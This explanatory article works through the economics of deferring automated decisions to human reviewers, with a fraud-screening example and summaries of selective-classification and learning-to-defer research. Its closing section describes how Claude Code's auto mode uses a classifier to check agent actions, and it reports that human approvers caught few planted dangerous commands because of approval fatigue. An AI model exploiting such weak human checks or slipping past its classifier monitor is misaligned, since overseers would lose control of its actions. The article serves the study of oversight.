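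The direction of the error matters too. If A is $500 but the shop thinks it is $250, it will approve payments with p between 0.02 and 0.04 without review. At p = 0.03, it accepts an expected loss of $15 to avoid a $10 review, so it is $5 worse off. If it thinks A is $1,000, it will review payments with p between 0.01 and 0.02. At p = 0.015, it spends $10 to avoid an expected loss of $7.50, so it is $2.50 worse off.

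Underestimating A therefore costs more per payment, but overestimating it may affect more payments, because most have a low risk of fraud. If 300 payments a day were spread evenly across the higher range and 1,000 across the lower one, the shop would lose about $1,500 a day by underestimating A and $2,500 by overestimating it.

Oard and colleagues recommend rerunning the calculation with different assumptions to see which ones change the decision. To allow for surprises that nobody can model, they suggest reviewing slightly more than the calculation recommends. They compare this to James Webb, the head of NASA, who told President Kennedy that the Apollo program would cost $20 billion after his engineers had estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. The extra review makes sense for a law firm that could lose a case over one document, but it would waste money for the shop in the last example, where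 reviewing too much is the more expensive mistake.

The upper cutoff depends on D instead. If D is between $25 and $100, the upper cutoff for a $10 review is between 0.60 and 0.90. The shop knows its profit on the order it refused, but it may not know whether the customer tried another card, bought the same thing elsewhere or stopped buying from the shop.

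## How the price of review sets the share of cases reviewed

Once the online shop has chosen its two cutoffs, it needs to know how many payments its staff will review. The price of a review sets the width of the review band, and the deferral rate is the share of the shop's payments with a p inside that band.

### Ten thousand payments at different prices

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 payments in a day, divided into seven groups by probability of fraud. As before, approving a fraud costs $500 and denying an honest customer costs $50.

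| Probability of fraud | Payments | Cheaper automatic decision | Its average cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8,000 | Approve | $2.50 |
| 1.5% | 1,000 | Approve | $7.50 |
| 3% | 500 | Approve | $15.00 |
| 10% | 250 | Deny | $45.00 |
| 40% | 150 | Deny | $30.00 |
| 85% | 60 | Deny | $7.50 |
| 97% | 40 | Deny | $1.50 |

If reviewers never make mistakes, a review is worth buying whenever it costs less than the amount in the last column. This gives the following deferral rates:

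| Cost of one review | Review band | Payments reviewed | Deferral rate | Total spent on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.004–0.96 | 9,960 | 99.6% | $19,920 |
| $5 | 0.01–0.90 | 1,960 | 19.6% | $9,800 |
| $10 | 0.02–0.80 | 900 | 9% | $9,000 |
| $25 | 0.05–0.50 | 400 | 4% | $10,000 |
| Above $45.45 | None | 0 | 0% | $0 |

The big drop between $2 and $5 happens at $2.50, because that is the average cost of approving one of the 8,000 safest payments. All of them go to review at $2.40 and none do at $2.60. Real payments wouldn't all share one value of p, so the drop would be less abrupt, but still steep wherever many payments have similar risks.

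The shop's costs change much less than its workload at this point. At $2 a review, checking the 8,000 safest payments saves 50 cents each, or $4,000 in total, but requires five times as many reviews.

Faster reviews can therefore require more staff. At $50 an hour, cutting a review from 6 minutes to 2.4 lowers its price from $5 to $2. Total review time would then rise from 196 hours a day to 398, because so many more payments would be worth checking.

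A firm that judges its reviews by their average result can also buy too many. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal calculate a break-even price for a whole set of reviews by dividing the losses they prevent by the share of cases deferred. For the 900 payments that the shop reviews at $10, the break-even price is $25.83. If the price rose to $20, the full set would still save money, but each of the 500 reviews at p = 0.03 would prevent $15 in losses, $5 less than it cost, and the shop would lose $2,500 on them.

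The same band can contain a very different share of cases at another firm. Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases whose probabilities cluster around 0.12 and 0.88, because their own record-matching software also gives mostly very high or very low scores. If half the cases belong to each cluster, the shop's $10 band would contain about 55 percent of all cases, compared with 9 percent of the shop's payments. If 70 percent belong to the lower cluster, the band would contain 71 percent.

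### The risk-coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a selective classifier as two functions, one that produces an answer and one that determines whether to use it. Coverage is the share of cases in which the answer is used, and risk is the average loss on those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

The shop's payments give several points on such a curve. With no reviews, coverage is 100 percent and the average loss per payment is $5.13. When a review costs $25, 400 payments are worth checking, and reviewing them reduces the average loss on the remaining 96 percent to $3.70. Reviewing another 500 reduces it only to $3.08, because the first reviews go to the payments with the largest expected losses.

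El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied the end of the curve where the classifier never errs. They assumed that the data contain no noise and that some rule in a known family is always right. If the family is finite, the classifier can avoid all mistakes by keeping every rule that fits its training examples and answering only when those rules agree. The share of cases it leaves unanswered shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. For some infinite families, however, they found data on which a classifier must leave every case unanswered to avoid errors. Fraud data are noisy, so the shop can't expect zero errors at any useful level of coverage.

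*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) lets the user choose an error rate instead. The method sorts labeled examples by the network's confidence and searches for a cutoff that keeps the true error rate below the target with 99.9 percent probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that misclassified about 6.5 percent of them when it answered every time.

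| Error target | Error on test photographs | Share left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 15.3% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 21.4% |

### A price, a cap on reviews or a cap on errors

Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred an error target because costs are often hard to state, for instance when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. But an error target implies a price for review. Tightening the target from 6 to 5 percent leaves about 94 more of the 5,000 test photographs undecided, and the network was wrong on about 47 of them. Tightening it from 2 to 1 percent leaves another 305 undecided, and the network was wrong on about 27 of those. If an error costs $100, each extra review saves about $50 in the first case and $9 in the second, so a firm that sets a 1 percent target is acting as if a review costs less than $9.

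*Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2004) sets out three versions of the problem. The cost-based version puts a price on each undecided case. The bounded-abstention version limits the share of undecided cases, and the bounded-improvement version limits the average cost of errors on the decided ones. Pietraszek added the two limits after finding in simulations that the price had a large effect on how many cases the software left undecided, which is a difficulty if the price is only a guess.

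All three versions lead to the same kind of cutoff on expected loss, but Franc and colleagues add that the rule may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the cutoff. Suppose the shop can review 1,000 payments a day. It should first review the 900 on which an automatic decision has an expected loss of at least $15, then pick 100 at random from the next 1,060, which are tied at $7.50. If the shop instead limits the average loss on automatic decisions to $3, it needs 1,058 reviews and the cutoff is still $7.50. A price of $7.50 per review would give the same cutoff.

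The three versions require different things from the operator and respond differently to a change in risk. Suppose that during a fraud attack, 500 of the safest payments each become 10 percent likely to be fraudulent.

| What the shop sets | What it needs to know | Reviews on a normal day | Reviews during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price of $10 per review | The cost of a review | 900 | 1,400 |
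| A cap of 900 reviews | How many cases its staff can handle | 900 | 900 |
| A cap of $3 on the average automatic loss | How much loss it will tolerate | 1,058 | 1,614 |

In every version, the shop needs estimates of p, A and D to choose which payments to review. With a price, it also needs staff who can handle a sudden rise in work. With a cap on reviews, Pietraszek suggests setting the cap by dividing the number of cases that people can process by the number that arrive. This makes the workload predictable, but during the attack the 500 payments at p = 0.03 go unreviewed because riskier ones use up the cap. With a cap on the average loss, the shop has to keep checking a sample of its automatic decisions to know whether it is meeting the cap.

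A cap on average loss can also let a firm do fewer reviews because it has more easy cases. If the number of payments at p = 0.005 doubled from 8,000 to 16,000, the shop could meet its $3 cap with 626 reviews instead of 1,058. The risky payments would be just as risky, but the additional safe ones would bring down the average.

A cap on the number of errors, rather than their cost, can be even weaker. About 245 of the shop's 10,000 payments are fraudulent, so the shop could approve everything without review, stay under a 3 percent error cap, and lose about $122,000 a day. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. A 90 percent guarantee can hold overall even if the set includes the right answer for 96 percent of common cases but under 1 percent of rare ones. Across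 15 data sets, setting a separate guarantee for each class raised the share of rare cases whose set included the right answer by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose a review costs $5 and the shop's software reports half the true probability of fraud. The shop sets its lower cutoff at a reported 0.01, but a payment with that score has a true probability of 0.02. Each day, 1,000 payments with a true probability of 0.015 get a score of 0.0075, so the software approves them without review. The shop loses an average of $7.50 on each, which is $2.50 more than a review would cost, or $2,500 more a day.

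No payment can reach the upper cutoff, because a score of 0.90 would require a true probability of 1.8. The software therefore never denies anything automatically, and the 40 payments that are 97 percent likely to be fraudulent go to a person. Overall, the deferral rate is 10 percent instead of 19.6 percent, even though the software ranks every payment correctly from safest to riskiest.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain why better calibration may not improve a risk-coverage curve. If a correction changes the confidence scores but keeps the cases in the same order, the software answers the same cases at each level of coverage. They tested temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw scores by a constant, on photographs in 100 categories. It made the stated confidence more accurate but barely improved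 the choice of which photographs to answer. Averaging five separately trained networks helped more because it changed the order of the cases.

A shop that sets a price still needs the correction, because it has to find the right point on the curve. Even a shop with a fixed number of reviews may need it when errors have unequal costs, a case that Rabanser and Papernot leave for future work. With the halved scores, a payment whose probability of fraud is p = 0.85 appears to be at 0.425, and so well worth reviewing. A shop with 900 reviews a day would use 100 of them on payments at p = 0.85 or 0.97 and leave 100 payments at p = 0.03 unreviewed.

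*Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) applied temperature scaling to software that classifies road crashes by severity. This reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing any predicted classes. But an average can hide the errors that matter most, which are those near a cutoff. When a review costs $5, the shop's lower cutoff is only 0.01, so an error of 0.033 near it could turn an automatic approval into a review or the reverse.

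Different risk estimates can lead to very different review rates at the same price. On the Columbia River data, Yu and colleagues found that Chow's confidence rule sent 31 percent of days to review, while a separately trained estimate of the software's errors sent 44 percent. An older hand-made rule reviewed 75 percent of days and caught 93 percent of the software's errors, but its daily cost was equal to that of 1.244 reviews, about twice the cost of using the software alone with a cost-based cutoff (0.596). Catching most errors is therefore poor evidence that a firm has chosen the right number of reviews.

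Calibration can also matter when a firm chooses its software. Sayin, Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, compared models by the value they produce when they can hand cases to people. They found that poorly calibrated complex models can do worse than simple, decades-old models that are easier to calibrate. Ranking models by accuracy alone misses this because it ignores which mistakes a person would have had the chance to correct.

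The probability also has to refer to the whole decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that good calibration for a piece of text doesn't ensure good calibration for the document. Suppose a loan form has ten fields and the software has a 99 percent chance of reading each one correctly. If the errors are independent, it has about a 90 percent chance of reading the whole form correctly.

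### How review can widen gaps between groups

A score can be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Suppose the shop's 60 payments at p = 0.85 are split equally between two countries, and the true probability is 0.95 for one and 0.75 for the other. At $10 a review, the software denies all 60 because 0.85 is above the upper cutoff of 0.80. But the 30 payments at 0.75 should go to a person, since about 7 or 8 of them are from honest customers.

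Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how accuracy changes for different groups when software answers only the cases it is most confident about. They used five data sets of photographs, X-rays and text on which models were known to learn misleading shortcuts. As the software answered fewer cases, average accuracy rose on all five. But accuracy for the group that started with the lowest fell on one data set, both rose and fell on three, and rose slowly on the fifth. On that fifth data set, answering half the cases instead of all of them raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent, while the next-worst group's rose from 77 to 95 percent.

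The X-ray data show how this can happen. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then label a patient who has fluid but no tube as healthy, with high confidence. Lowering the confidence cutoff for automatic decisions won't help this patient, and raising it may send many other cases to a doctor first. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, deciding fewer cases automatically raises the software's accuracy on a group if that accuracy starts above 50 percent and lowers it if it starts below.

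These data sets are a hard test because the researchers chose them for containing misleading shortcuts. The accuracy figures cover only the automatic decisions. A group could still get better decisions overall if good reviewers handle its difficult cases, although its members might wait longer.

More recent work has also measured which groups go to review. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so they may go without an automatic decision most often. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found a milder pattern in software that predicts students' answers. When the software left 20 percent of all cases undecided, the share undecided was between 19 and 22 percent for each gender. It was 15 to 18 percent for students in Years 5 to 8 and 22 to 29 percent for those in Years 9 to 11, probably because older students get harder questions.

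A firm may want to review one category of cases more often than others. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that three common methods sent the rarer class to people disproportionately often. At $10 a review, the shop's rule does this too, since it reviews about 41 percent of frauds and 8 percent of honest payments. The shop is trying to find fraud, so this difference isn't unfair in the way that a higher rate for honest customers from one country might be.

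Jones and colleagues trained models to minimize the loss on whichever group was doing worst. The worst group's accuracy then improved consistently as coverage fell, although small gaps remained on two data sets. The method requires a group label for each training example, which many firms don't record.

Changing the confidence score is simpler but less reliable. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three image models on photographs of birds in front of land or water. They measured confidence as the gap between a model's two highest class scores and set a cutoff meant to answer 80 percent of photographs. The share answered in the worst-served group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. Using only the highest score reduced this difference to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second collection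 of photographs, showing everyday objects in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model, using only the highest score was no better than adding random noise to the original score, which evens out review rates by making the choice of cases less informed.

Sahoo and colleagues also prove that groups have equal coverage at every possible cutoff only if the score is independent of group membership. If two groups of customers have different fraud rates, a score that is accurate for both can't meet this condition. The shop can still choose cutoffs that equalize the review rates, but it will then review some payments that aren't worth the price of review or skip some that are.

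Another approach is to send a case to review when the automatic decision looks unfair, as well as when it looks uncertain. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested this approach on records used to predict reoffending in Wisconsin and found that it reduced the differences in error rates between demographic groups. The reduction was larger when the software flagged every case that matched a general pattern of discrimination, without requiring evidence from similar individuals. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that researchers usually check such methods only on broad groups. A method that evens out error rates between men and women, for example, could still leave a large gap for older women from one ethnic minority.

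## Reviewers who make mistakes: learning to defer

Until now, the online shop's cutoffs have been based on a reviewer who is always right. A real reviewer approves some frauds and turns away some honest customers, and these mistakes cost the shop as much as the same mistakes by the software. Accounting for them narrows the review band, mostly by lowering its upper cutoff.

### Cutoffs for a fallible reviewer

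Let m be the share of fraudulent payments that the reviewer approves (1 minus the catch rate), and f the share of honest payments that the reviewer denies. A review then costs c + pmA + (1 − p)fD on average. The second term is the expected loss from missed fraud, and the third is the expected loss from wrong denials.

Approving still costs pA and denying still costs (1 − p)D. Setting the cost of review equal to each of these gives the new cutoffs:

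| | Reviewer who never errs | Reviewer who makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cutoff | c/A | (c + fD) / (A(1 − m) + fD) |
| Upper cutoff | 1 − c/D | (D(1 − f) − c) / (D(1 − f) + mA) |

Suppose a review costs $5, and the reviewer misses 20 percent of frauds and denies 5 percent of honest payments. As before, A is $500 and D is $50. The lower cutoff is 7.50/402.50, or about 0.019, and the upper is 42.50/147.50, or about 0.29. With a perfect reviewer, the band would run from 0.01 to 0.90.

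The next table applies this to the five groups of payments that the shop would send to a perfect reviewer at this price.

| Probability of fraud | Payments a day | Best automatic decision | Perfect review | Fallible review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1,000 | $7.50 (approve) | $5 | $8.96 |
| 3% | 500 | $15.00 (approve) | $5 | $10.43 |
| 10% | 250 | $45.00 (deny) | $5 | $17.25 |
| 40% | 150 | $30.00 (deny) | $5 | $46.50 |
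| 85% | 60 | $7.50 (deny) | $5 | $90.38 |

Only the groups at 3 and 10 percent are still worth reviewing, so the shop should review 750 payments a day instead of 1,960. Those 750 reviews save about $9,200 a day compared with full automation. If the shop ignored reviewer mistakes and reviewed all 1,960, it would save only about $300.

The upper cutoff falls so far because an automatic denial never lets a fraud through, while this reviewer approves one fraud in five. At p = 0.40, missed frauds cost an average of $40 per review, which is already more than the $30 cost of denying the payment. The reviewer's wrong denials hardly affect the cutoff, which would be 0.30 even if the reviewer never made one.

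A cheaper review wouldn't help at p = 0.40 either. Of 100 such payments, the reviewer would approve 57 honest ones and 8 frauds, so a payment that passed review would still have a 12 percent chance of being fraudulent. This is above the shop's switching point of 9 percent, so the shop should deny the payment even after the reviewer approves it. The same is true of any payment with p above 0.32, so the shop shouldn't let the reviewer decide these payments even if reviews were free.

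The harm comes from treating the reviewer's decision as final. If the software could overrule an approval at p = 0.85, the review would waste $5 but wouldn't add $85 in missed fraud. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies this kind of software, which learns to correct an expert's answer after paying for it.

Mistakes also reduce the highest price worth paying for any review, from AD/(A + D) to (1 − m − f) × AD/(A + D). For the shop, the new maximum is 75 percent of $45.45, or about $34. A reviewer who approves everything has m = 1 and f = 0, which makes their reviews worth nothing.

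These figures use the same m and f for every payment. Reviewers might find the riskiest frauds easier to recognize, and if they missed only 5 percent of them, the upper cutoff would be about 0.59. The shop would need to measure the catch rate separately for payments near each cutoff.

### From an unsure machine to a better-placed person

Reviewer accuracy can also vary between payments with the same p. Suppose two payments each have a 10 percent chance of fraud. The first is a gift-card order, a type the reviewer knows well, with m and f both at 0.05. The second uses a foreign business card, and for these payments the reviewer misses 70 percent of frauds and denies 20 percent of honest payments. Reviewing the first costs $9.75 on average, and reviewing the second costs $49. Since denying either one costs $45, the shop should review the first and automatically deny the second, even though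 the software gives both the same p.

Madras and colleagues based learning to defer on this comparison. Older reject-option methods apply the same penalty to every case the software hands over. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the loss from the reviewer's decision on the case, and can add a fixed charge for the review. The two approaches are equivalent if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case.

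Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, with software that predicted who would reoffend. They simulated a judge and reversed its decisions on younger defendants 30 percent of the time. This judge was less accurate overall than the software, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone. The software learned to pass more of the older defendants' cases to the judge, whose decisions on them were reliable. However, the simulated judge also had data on whether each defendant later committed a violent offense, which was part of what the software had to predict.

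### One loss for the software and the reviewer

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) defines a single loss for the whole system, which is the software's loss if the software decides the case and the reviewer's if it defers. When every mistake adds a loss of 1 and reviews themselves add none, the best rule is to defer a case if the reviewer is at least as likely as the software to decide it correctly.

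A price per review, c, is added to this loss when the system defers. The loss from deferring is then c if the reviewer is right and 1 + c if the reviewer is wrong. If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, deferring is worthwhile only when the reviewer is at least 10 percentage points more likely than the software to be right. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also defines the cost of an expert as prediction loss plus a known fee.

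This loss is hard to minimize directly. Training makes many small adjustments, and most of them don't change the number of mistakes, so counting mistakes doesn't show which direction is better. Researchers therefore use a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "review" as an extra answer. For the shop, the software would divide 100 percent among approve, deny and review, then choose the option with the largest share. If q is the share given to an option, the loss on one payment is −log q(correct answer), plus −log q(review) if the reviewer judged that payment correctly. Suppose a payment is 70 percent likely to be honest and the reviewer has a 90 percent chance of judging it correctly. The expected loss is lowest when approve gets about 37 percent, deny 16 percent and review 47 percent, so the software sends the payment to a person.

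They prove that this surrogate is consistent, so minimizing it over all possible models leads to the same decisions as minimizing the true loss. Consistency is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't guarantee good results from a simple model or a small data set.

*Who Should Predict?* (2023) considers a different guarantee, called realizable consistency. A surrogate loss has this property if minimizing it finds a classifier and deferral rule that together make no mistakes, whenever the family being trained contains such a pair. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate lacks this property. A fraud team is unlikely to have such a pair available, so it still needs to test any of these methods on its own payments.

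*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) identifies a problem that matters more for pricing. The share given to review implies a probability that the reviewer is right, calculated by dividing that share by the remainder. In the example above, 47 divided by 53 gives about 0.9, as it should. But the method allows the share to exceed 50 percent, which implies a probability above 1. This happened for 39.4 percent of the 10,000 small photographs in a test with a simulated expert.

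Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no estimate for each answer and another for whether the reviewer will be right. On the same photographs, the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy was 3.0 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for the original method after they capped its probabilities at 1. The original method can still send the right cases to people when reviews are free, because that depends only on which share is largest. To decide whether a $5 review is worthwhile, the shop also needs to know how much more likely the reviewer is than the model to be right.

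### Adding review to a finished model

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that including a price in these surrogates can make the software itself less accurate. In Mozannar and Sontag's general version, each option's weight is the cost of the most expensive option minus its own cost. If the reviewer misses a fraud, review is the most expensive option at $505, while approving the fraud costs $500. Training therefore gives a weight of 5 to approving a payment known to be fraudulent.

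A weight of 5 is negligible next to the 505 given to denial, but the effect grows with the price of review and the number of possible answers. Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, and the reviewer is sure to be wrong. With two possible answers, the ideal division still gives the correct answer about 92 percent. With 100, it gives the correct answer only 10 percent and each wrong answer about 1 percent, a difference that is hard to learn from limited data. In a test with photographs in 100 categories, the software fitted its training data less well as the price rose. The effect should be much smaller in an approve-or-deny system, which has only two automatic answers.

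They solve this by leaving the price out of training. The developer trains the software to estimate the right answer and, separately, the reviewer's chance of error. The software then defers if its own chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than the price. They also tried training a separate deferral rule on top of a finished classifier.

On three collections of photographs, these methods did better than the earlier surrogates at most deferral rates, particularly when few cases went to the expert. The "expert" was another neural network, trained on only some of the categories. Narasimhan and colleagues note that the approach depends on a good classifier, because mistakes in its probabilities carry over into the deferral decisions.

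The online shop can do the same by estimating p, m and f for each type of payment and putting them into the cutoff formulas. This is worthwhile only if the payment record helps predict the reviewer's mistakes. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies software that passes cases to a second model, warns that if the second model's outputs are hard to predict, a learned rule may end up the same as a confidence cutoff. If tiredness or haste causes most of a reviewer's mistakes, average values of m and f may work just as well.

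### The case for training both together

Mozannar and Sontag argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule jointly, because a simple classifier may not be able to handle every kind of case. If reviewers are excellent at judging gift-card orders, joint training can fit the classifier only to the other orders. A classifier trained alone has to compromise between accuracy on gift-card orders and accuracy on the rest.

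They tested this in 200 trials with artificial data, in which a simulated expert was skilled at one of two groups of cases. The joint method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the parts separately, but only when the classifier ignored every training case that the expert had judged correctly. Joint training did no better than separate training with two other settings, including the only one with the consistency guarantee.

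Joint training may also help when data are scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert, the combined system was right 70 percent of the time after joint training and 62 percent after separate training. The difference is partly because the joint method trained one network instead of two.

Neither result included a charge for reviews, and adding one could change which method is better. Mozannar and Sontag also used photographs with labels from about fifty people each, and simulated a typical person by drawing from those labels. Their joint method was right on 96.3 percent of photographs and sent 48 percent to the person, while the separate method was right on 95.1 percent and sent 21 percent. For every 1,000 photographs, the joint method avoided 12 mistakes but required 278 more reviews, or about 23 reviews per mistake avoided. The separate method is therefore cheaper if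 a review costs more than about 4 percent of the cost of a mistake.

### When the choice of cases changes the reviewer

Most of this theory treats the reviewer's accuracy on a given case as fixed, whatever other cases are in the queue. *Too Much of the Same* tested that assumption on 226 people recruited online. Each person classified 150 pictures of galaxies, all handed over by a learning-to-defer system, as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, and the other two groups saw sets in which 90 percent of the pictures were of one kind. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

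People were worse at recognizing whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 79 percent of the time when 10 percent of the pictures were smooth, 72 percent when half were, and 62 percent when 90 percent were. Exploratory analysis suggested that this happened because people began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers and switched to the wrong one.

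The shop's queue would be just as uneven. The 750 payments in its revised band include about 40 frauds, so about 95 percent are honest. If the galaxy result carried over, reviewers would deny more honest customers than they would with a balanced queue. If f rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the lower cutoff would rise to 0.031, and the 500 payments at p = 0.03 would no longer be worth reviewing. Removing them would change the mix again, so the shop would have to measure f after each change to its cutoffs.

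The effect might be weaker among fraud analysts, who already expect most payments to be legitimate. The researchers suggest telling reviewers that the cases may be unevenly distributed, which the shop could easily try.

### Where the reviewers' decisions come from

To learn when a reviewer makes mistakes, the software needs past cases with both the reviewer's decision and the right answer. Methods for teams of reviewers often require every person's decision on every training case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, call this requirement the main barrier to using such methods. If nine fraud analysts each normally handle 2,900 different applications, having all nine judge every application would raise the number of decisions from about 26,000 to 235,000.

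Their method, DeCCaF, needs only one analyst's decision per application. A single model learns from the whole team's records and predicts whether a given analyst will be right. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) goes further by using a few decisions from each expert to generate artificial ones for the remaining cases. Mozannar and Sontag did something similar for a single reviewer, using labels on 5,000 photographs to predict where people would err on another 50,000.

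Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications to open bank accounts, about 1 percent of which were fraudulent. A separate model first flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF assigned each of these to one of nine simulated analysts or to a classifier. Across a range of error costs and workloads, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4 percent. Because every test required about 90 percent of the flagged applications to go to the analysts, the results show the value of choosing the right person for each case but not how many cases are worth reviewing.

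The study's figures allow a rough estimate of what a review was worth. In one scenario, wrongly rejecting an applicant cost 5.7 percent as much as accepting a fraud. Among the flagged applications, the analysts missed about 17 percent of the frauds and rejected about 28 percent of the honest applicants. If accepting a fraud costs $1,000, sending every flagged application to these analysts would save about $17 per application compared with rejecting them all. A review would therefore be worth buying only if it cost less than about $17.

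### Simulated experts

The analysts in this test were simulated with formulas, and most other studies also use simulated experts. These experts often label some categories of photographs perfectly and guess on the rest. Software can learn this pattern easily, so the results probably overstate what a firm would gain with real staff. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) still relies largely on artificial tests, but it includes a test that uses real people's labels for photographs.

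Simulating reviewers makes sense because large public data sets with several people's decisions on each case are rare and expensive to create, and because a simulation lets researchers compare a method with the best possible answer. Alves and colleagues made their simulated analysts more realistic by letting the chance of error depend on the details of each application. But they also designed the analysts so that each one's decisions would cost less on average than rejecting every flagged application, which a firm can't assume about its own reviewers.

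A firm that already has reviewers can test them directly. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, point out that the whole system's accuracy doesn't show how much deferring contributed to it. If the software records what it would have decided on each reviewed case, the firm can compare that decision with the reviewer's once it knows the right answer. Without that record, it can compare cases just above and just below the cutoff for review, which should be similar except for who decided them. This second method measures the effect of deferring only at the cutoff, but that is where the firm most needs to know it, because a small change in the reviewer's accuracy there can change which decision is cheapest.

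### When no reviewer is available

A classifier that has learned to leave some cases to people may decide those cases badly when no reviewer is available. Alves and colleagues consider joint training unsuitable for real systems for this reason, since reviewers take days off and work different shifts. In Mozannar and Sontag's test with human labels, the jointly trained classifier was 99.2 percent accurate on the photographs it kept. That figure excludes the 48 percent it handed over, which it would have to classify itself if the reviewers were away.

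Separate training avoids much of this risk because the classifier learns from all the cases. According to Alves and colleagues, later theory shows that separate training can also have the realizable consistency guarantee. With a separately trained and well-calibrated p, the online shop can simply fall back on the switching point of 0.09 as its only cutoff. If the shop prefers joint training, it should first measure what the classifier's mistakes would cost on a day with no reviews.

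## How accurate human reviewers are in practice

The shop example has so far assumed that the reviewer catches 80 percent of frauds, but measured catch rates can be much lower. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported a catch rate of 13.6 percent for people supervising its coding agent, Claude Code.

### From permission prompts to auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, so nearly every risky action went to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. It attributed the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

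Auto mode, introduced that month, hands most of these decisions to software. Searching files and editing files inside the project need no check. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, a language model that compares the action with what the user asked for. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. Claude Code goes back to asking a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

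The decision rule helps explain this design, though Anthropic doesn't use it to do so. A review can never be worth more than D, the loss from a wrong denial, because the system could always deny instead. If a blocked agent usually finds another route, a wrong denial wastes a few seconds of computing, which is a much smaller loss than interrupting a developer. After several blocks the agent may be stuck, so another wrong denial would do more harm and a review may be worth the interruption.

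Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the starting mode on every plan.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the 13.6 percent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

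Only 143 testers refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the position of the planted prompt. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

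Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also weren't working in their own code, so a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. A developer guarding a live customer database would probably do better. One planted prompt per person is unlike normal work, and the published results don't include how often testers refused safe commands. These problems make 13.6 percent a poor estimate for any particular team, but they seem unlikely to account for the whole gap between 13.6 and 89.

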